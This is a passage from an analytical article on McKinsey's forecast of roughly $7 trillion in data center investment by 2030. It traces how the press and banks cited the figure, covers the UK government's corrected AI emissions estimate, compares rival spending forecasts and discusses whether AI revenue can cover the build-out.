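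A difference in scope may not fully explain why McKinsey's estimates differ. In the October article, McKinsey expected spending on mechanical and electrical systems to exceed $250 billion by 2030. A year later, Zegeye and colleagues put power and cooling equipment at $720 billion for AI data centers alone. Unless the first figure is annual, McKinsey nearly tripled its estimate without changing its projection of gigawatts.

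The 2025 figure of $1.7 trillion, which McKinsey repeated in 2026 in *Colocation data centers*, is easier to explain. It leaves out computing hardware but covers both AI and ordinary data centers. AI facilities account for $1.6 trillion in the base scenario, and builders and energizers receive another $0.3 trillion for non-AI work, some of which pays for power plants. The total is between $1.6 trillion and $1.9 trillion, depending on how much of the non-AI spending is counted.

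In its article on data center design, McKinsey estimates that better planning and standardized parts could save up to $250 billion on construction. That is about 15 percent of the $1.7 trillion, which excludes hardware, but less than 4 percent of the $6.7 trillion total, which includes it.

Others who repeat the number can easily leave out the exclusion. EcoPortal's *5 datos que revelan cómo la carrera por los centros de datos* (2026), a Spanish-language news article, gives $1.7 trillion as the investment in AI data centers and lists technological equipment among its uses.

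## How the estimates have been cited and how they compare with later evidence

### Citations in the press and by banks

In May 2025, IT Brew, a news site for technology workers, published a fairly complete summary of McKinsey's estimate in *Is $7 trillion really the magic number*. The article included the 2030 date, all three AI scenarios, and the split between AI and ordinary computing. But its opening assigned all of the nearly $7 trillion to AI data centers, which overstates their share by about $1.5 trillion.

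IT Brew also asked two executives whether the number was realistic. Wes Cummins, who runs the data center developer Applied Digital, called it "on the high end" because companies would struggle to build that much and find enough power in five years. Steven Lim of NTT Global Data Centers thought it was possible if demand kept growing steadily, but worried about tariffs and a shortage of skilled labor. Neither was judging whether demand would require that much spending.

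In July 2025, MUFG cited the AI totals correctly and kept the scenarios and technical notes. However, it called the requirement projected "spend" and charted several years of it against a single year of national GDP. The $5.2 trillion averages less than $0.9 trillion a year, about 40 percent of the GDP of Brazil, the smallest economy on the chart, but the chart makes it look larger than Germany's $4.7 trillion economy.

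EcoPortal made two further mistakes in October 2026. McKinsey expected demand for data center *capacity* to almost triple by 2030, and EcoPortal wrote that *investment* would triple. It also turned AI's projected share of capacity in 2030, about 70 percent, into a statement about the growth of total demand.

Some confusion comes from different forecasts that share a number. In early 2026 the market research firm Dell'Oro Group expected data center capex to reach "$1.7 trillion by 2030", as Business Journal Daily reported. That figure is for spending in the year 2030 alone and includes computing hardware. McKinsey has also published a figure of $1.7 trillion by 2030, but it is a cumulative total through 2030 and excludes that hardware.

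Lee and Greenbaum wrote in May 2026 that figures of $4 trillion to $8 trillion "over the next five years" were prominent in market commentary, but they did not say where the figures came from. The range is close to McKinsey's low and high AI scenarios of $3.7 trillion and $7.9 trillion. If McKinsey was the source, commentators had moved the period forward by a year without changing the amounts.

### The UK government's projections and its emissions error

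McKinsey's medium-case projection for the UK government has British demand for data center capacity growing from 1.8 GW in 2024 to 9.6 GW in 2035. The low and high cases for 2035 are 7.4 GW and 13.6 GW, according to Gabbatiss (2026) in *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher*, an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) used the projections to argue for government intervention.

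DSIT also used the projections to estimate greenhouse gas emissions, writing in July 2025 that AI computing in the UK would emit between 0.025 and 0.142 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035. Gabbatiss showed that this could not be right. The high figure covered 11.2 GW of AI data centers, so their emissions would have to average less than 2 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. The government's target for the whole grid is 50 grams by 2030. If gas supplied 5 percent of the data centers' electricity, they would emit about 2 million tonnes, more than ten times DSIT's highest estimate.

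DSIT withdrew the assessment after Carbon Brief asked about it, and published new figures on April 20, 2026. According to the list of corrections to the UK government's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026), AI computing could emit 34 to 123 million tonnes over ten years, or 0.9 to 3.4 percent of the UK's projected total. *UK quietly increases AI emissions forecast 100-fold* (Bambridge, 2026) compares the 123 million tonnes with the old 0.142 million. The new number is almost 900 times the old one, but it covers a decade and the old one covers a single year. The new totals average 3.4 to 12.3 million tonnes a year, which is 87 to 136 times the old figures, so the headline's "100-fold" is about right.

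McKinsey's demand projection in gigawatts probably did not cause the discrepancy. At the target of 50 grams, 0.142 million tonnes would correspond to only about 0.4 GW of data centers, so the projection would have had to be almost 30 times too high to explain the difference. The mistake more likely came later, when DSIT converted computing demand into electricity or electricity into emissions. DSIT used McKinsey's assumptions for the first conversion and its own model for the second. An economist on loan from the consultancy Cambridge Econometrics helped develop that model, and DSIT kept responsibility for the results. DSIT has explained the change only as "new analysis", and neither it nor Carbon Brief attributes the error to McKinsey.

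The corrected text still seems to contain an error of the same kind. DSIT expects AI computing in the UK to consume 0.1 to 0.5 trillion cubic meters of water in 2035. It probably meant liters, because even the low end is hundreds of times more water than the heat from 11.2 GW of computers could evaporate.

### Spending in 2025 and 2026

McKinsey's average is about $1.1 trillion a year. By comparison, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025 and plan to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026, based on figures that Fortune published in October 2026. Other totals for 2025 differ. RSM's *No end in sight* gives $379 billion for five companies, based on their annual filings, while Van Nieuwerburgh gives more than $400 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The difference probably comes from leases and from financial years that end in different months.

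Each of these totals measures something different from McKinsey's estimate. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) explains that hyperscalers' capex includes projects unrelated to AI and leaves out private companies and most of the world outside the United States. It also excludes utilities' power plants and rented data centers.

Goldman Sachs tried to correct for this by adding capex by private and foreign companies, subtracting what hyperscalers were already spending in 2022, and removing leases where another company had already counted the equipment. This gave about $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the United States. Two other methods, one based on suppliers' profits and one on government and trade data, gave similar results. Averaging the methods, Goldman Sachs put total AI investment since 2022 at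 $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026.

Companies are spending at least as fast as McKinsey's base scenario requires for 2025 and 2026, the first two of its six years. If yearly additions grow steadily, about 28 of the scenario's 125 GW of AI capacity were due in those two years, and a proportional share of its $5.2 trillion is $1.2 trillion. Goldman Sachs' figures imply spending of about $0.8 trillion from 2023 through 2025. Spending rose every year, so at least a third of that fell in 2025. Adding 2026 spending brings the two-year total to at least $1.3 trillion.

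Companies building data centers are not necessarily adding gigawatts as fast as they are increasing spending, because they pay for land, buildings and equipment well before a data center opens. Nearly all server makers benefited from more expensive memory in early 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026), so some of the extra spending also reflects higher prices for the same equipment.

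Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to rise from 0.9 percent of world GDP in 2026 to 1.3 percent in 2027 and 1.4 percent in 2028. McKinsey estimated the total investment required, including for ordinary data centers, at about 1 percent of world GDP a year.

Official construction statistics give a much smaller number. US spending on data center buildings reached a record annual pace of $85 billion, according to Downing (2026), in *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*. This Census Bureau figure excludes the servers and racks inside. Although it also covers buildings for ordinary computing, it is only about 15 percent of Goldman Sachs' estimate of US investment in AI.

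### Rival forecasts

Most other forecasters publish spending per year, so comparing their figures with McKinsey's requires adding up the years. In August 2025, Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Capex to Grow at 21 Percent CAGR Through 2029* (2025) forecast worldwide data center capex of $1.2 trillion in 2029. In early 2026, Dell'Oro forecast almost $1 trillion for 2026 and $1.7 trillion for 2030. By August 2026, Dell'Oro Group's *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030* (2026) put the 2030 figure at more than $3 trillion.

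The accounting and consulting firm PwC commissioned Oxford Economics to model spending in 46 countries and territories, which account for most of the world's data center investment. PwC's *data centre outlook* projects that annual capex on buildings and the equipment inside them will rise from $800 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2030. Lee and Greenbaum cover only AI but include power. Their baseline rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031 and totals $7.6 trillion over the six years.

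Bain & Company, a consulting firm that competes with McKinsey, projects $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion for nearly 150 GW of new capacity by 2030 (Dina, 2026, *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*). JLL expects about $3 trillion over five years for 100 GW.

The table compares these forecasts over the same period, 2026 through 2030, in trillions of dollars. The Dell'Oro and PwC figures are based on steady growth between the first and last years, with Dell'Oro's 2025 forecast extended by one year at the same 21 percent growth rate. The Lee and Greenbaum figure is the published total minus 2031. The McKinsey total is reduced by a tenth to exclude 2025, in line with that year's share of new AI capacity.

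| Forecast | Scope | 2026 | 2030 | Total, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JLL, January 2026 | All data centers | – | – | about 3 |
| PwC, September 2026 | All data centers | 0.8 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| McKinsey, April 2025 | AI data centers and power | – | – | 4.7 |
| Dell'Oro Group, August 2025 | All data centers | 0.7 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Bain, September 2026 | New data center capacity | – | – | 5.0–6.5 |
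| McKinsey, April 2025 | All data centers and power | – | – | 6.0 |
| Lee and Greenbaum, May 2026 | AI data centers and power | 0.8 | – | 6.0 |
| Dell'Oro Group, early 2026 | All data centers | 1.0 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Dell'Oro Group, August 2026 | All data centers | 1.0 | 3.0 | 9.3 |

McKinsey's total is near the middle of the forecasts, but those below it have weaknesses. PwC's starting point looks too low, since its figure of $800 billion for all data centers in 2026 is less than Goldman Sachs' estimate for AI alone. JLL allows only $1 trillion to $2 trillion for chips and networking in 100 GW of data centers. That is $10 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, while most recent estimates for AI data centers are well above $20 billion per gigawatt.

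Lee and Greenbaum's total is more than a quarter higher than McKinsey's total for AI. They started from Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's sales and assumed that Nvidia receives 75 percent of all spending on computing hardware. They describe the result as a framework for testing assumptions, not a forecast. It shows what investors in March 2026 expected suppliers to sell, but it is not independent evidence that customers will need that much computing.

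Dell'Oro's five-year total rose by about 80 percent in a year. The firm attributes its latest increase to hyperscalers' higher spending plans, higher projections of data center capacity and higher commodity prices. It expects Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft to account for about half of spending in 2030, or $1.5 trillion. That is about twice what they plan to spend in 2026, so their spending would grow much more slowly than it has recently. The other half is less certain. All other buyers together would have to increase their spending about fourfold, from less than $0.4 trillion. Many of them are AI developers and "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, and they have much less cash than the hyperscalers.

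Forecasts for the next two years are even higher than Dell'Oro's path. Bank of America expects data center spending to grow from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2.1 trillion in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026). At steady growth, those three years alone would total about $4.5 trillion. The market research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). TrendForce's figures include any spending by these companies on things other than data centers.

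Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion for the United States alone from 2025 through 2032, which covers 183 GW completed by 2032 and part of another 118 GW due later. That averages $1.3 trillion a year, more than McKinsey's average for the whole world. By contrast, the International Energy Agency expects $4 trillion of spending by 2030 (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*), which fits its lower projection of electricity use. Some Wall Street analysts were also trimming their forecasts in November 2026 (Thoelcke, 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*).

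McKinsey has not published a revised global total. In March 2026, its article *The $7 trillion data center build-out* stated that spending "could reach $7 trillion by 2030", without a new calculation. McKinsey repeated the number in mid-2026 in an article for a Financial Times energy forum, citing the March article. The $7 trillion figure therefore still appears to be the April 2025 estimate, rounded up, although McKinsey has since raised its projection of US demand considerably.

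### Whether revenue can pay for the investment

Bain's main objection to the build-out is that AI companies may not earn enough to pay for it. Bain expects annual spending on AI infrastructure, including upgrades to existing data centers, to reach as much as $1.5 trillion by 2031. Cloud providers have typically put about 25 percent of their revenue into capital spending. If the AI industry does the same, it will need about $6 trillion of revenue a year. At that ratio, McKinsey's average of $1.1 trillion a year would require about $4.5 trillion of annual revenue.

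Bain expects existing kinds of AI products to earn $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion by 2031, mostly from businesses, which is at least $4.2 trillion short of the required revenue. Bain suggests that chatbots with advertising could add $200 billion or more, self-driving vehicles and other automation $400 billion, and robots and simulations $900 billion. These total about $1.5 trillion, so about $2.7 trillion would have to come from products that don't exist yet. A year earlier, Bain & Company (2025) had put the required revenue at $2 trillion a year by 2030 and the gap at $800 billion.

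The $6 trillion figure depends heavily on the 25 percent ratio of capital spending to revenue, which is not a break-even point. If the industry put 40 percent of its revenue into capital spending, it would need $3.75 trillion. The revenue needed to cover data center costs alone is lower still. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running 1 GW costs $8.5 billion a year, which implies about $1.3 trillion a year for the 156 GW of AI capacity that McKinsey projects for 2030, or $2 trillion if the equipment lasts only three years. Revenue would also have to cover researchers, other staff and profit. But the industry could pay for its data centers with much less than $6 trillion, though probably not with much less than Bain's forecast for existing products.

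According to ITPro, McKinsey gives several reasons to expect lasting demand: most organizations deploying AI report good results, language models show no sign of an imminent plateau, and hyperscalers have raised capital spending by about 50 percent a year since 2022 while keeping strong margins and cash flow. The claim about cash flow has become weaker, because Van Nieuwerburgh finds that the five largest spenders' capital spending will exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. These companies increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private lenders, which spreads the losses more widely if revenue falls short of expectations.

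Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to reach 2.8 percent of US GDP in 2028, which is within the 2 to 5 percent range it gives for the peaks of earlier technology booms. Van Nieuwerburgh projects a higher average of 3.6 percent over eight years, which would exceed the US canal, railroad, electrification, highway and telecommunications booms. Under either projection, companies could lose money on the investment even if the country can afford it.

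AI data centers also need continuing revenue in a way that railroads did not. PwC estimates that every dollar spent on construction commits the market to about $12 of computing equipment, including later replacements. If AI revenue stops growing, owners can choose not to replace the equipment. That would limit their losses, but much of the later spending in these forecasts would not happen.

The best evidence against Bain's concern is that computing capacity is scarce. According to Thoelcke, companies that rent out AI chips told investors in late 2026 that customers were lined up for years. But *Dell'Oro lifts data centre capex forecast on AI demand* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that many businesses are still deciding whether AI justifies major spending on their own systems. Some of the chip renters' customers are also AI developers that pay with investors' money, so their orders depend partly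 on the expectations of future revenue that Bain questions.
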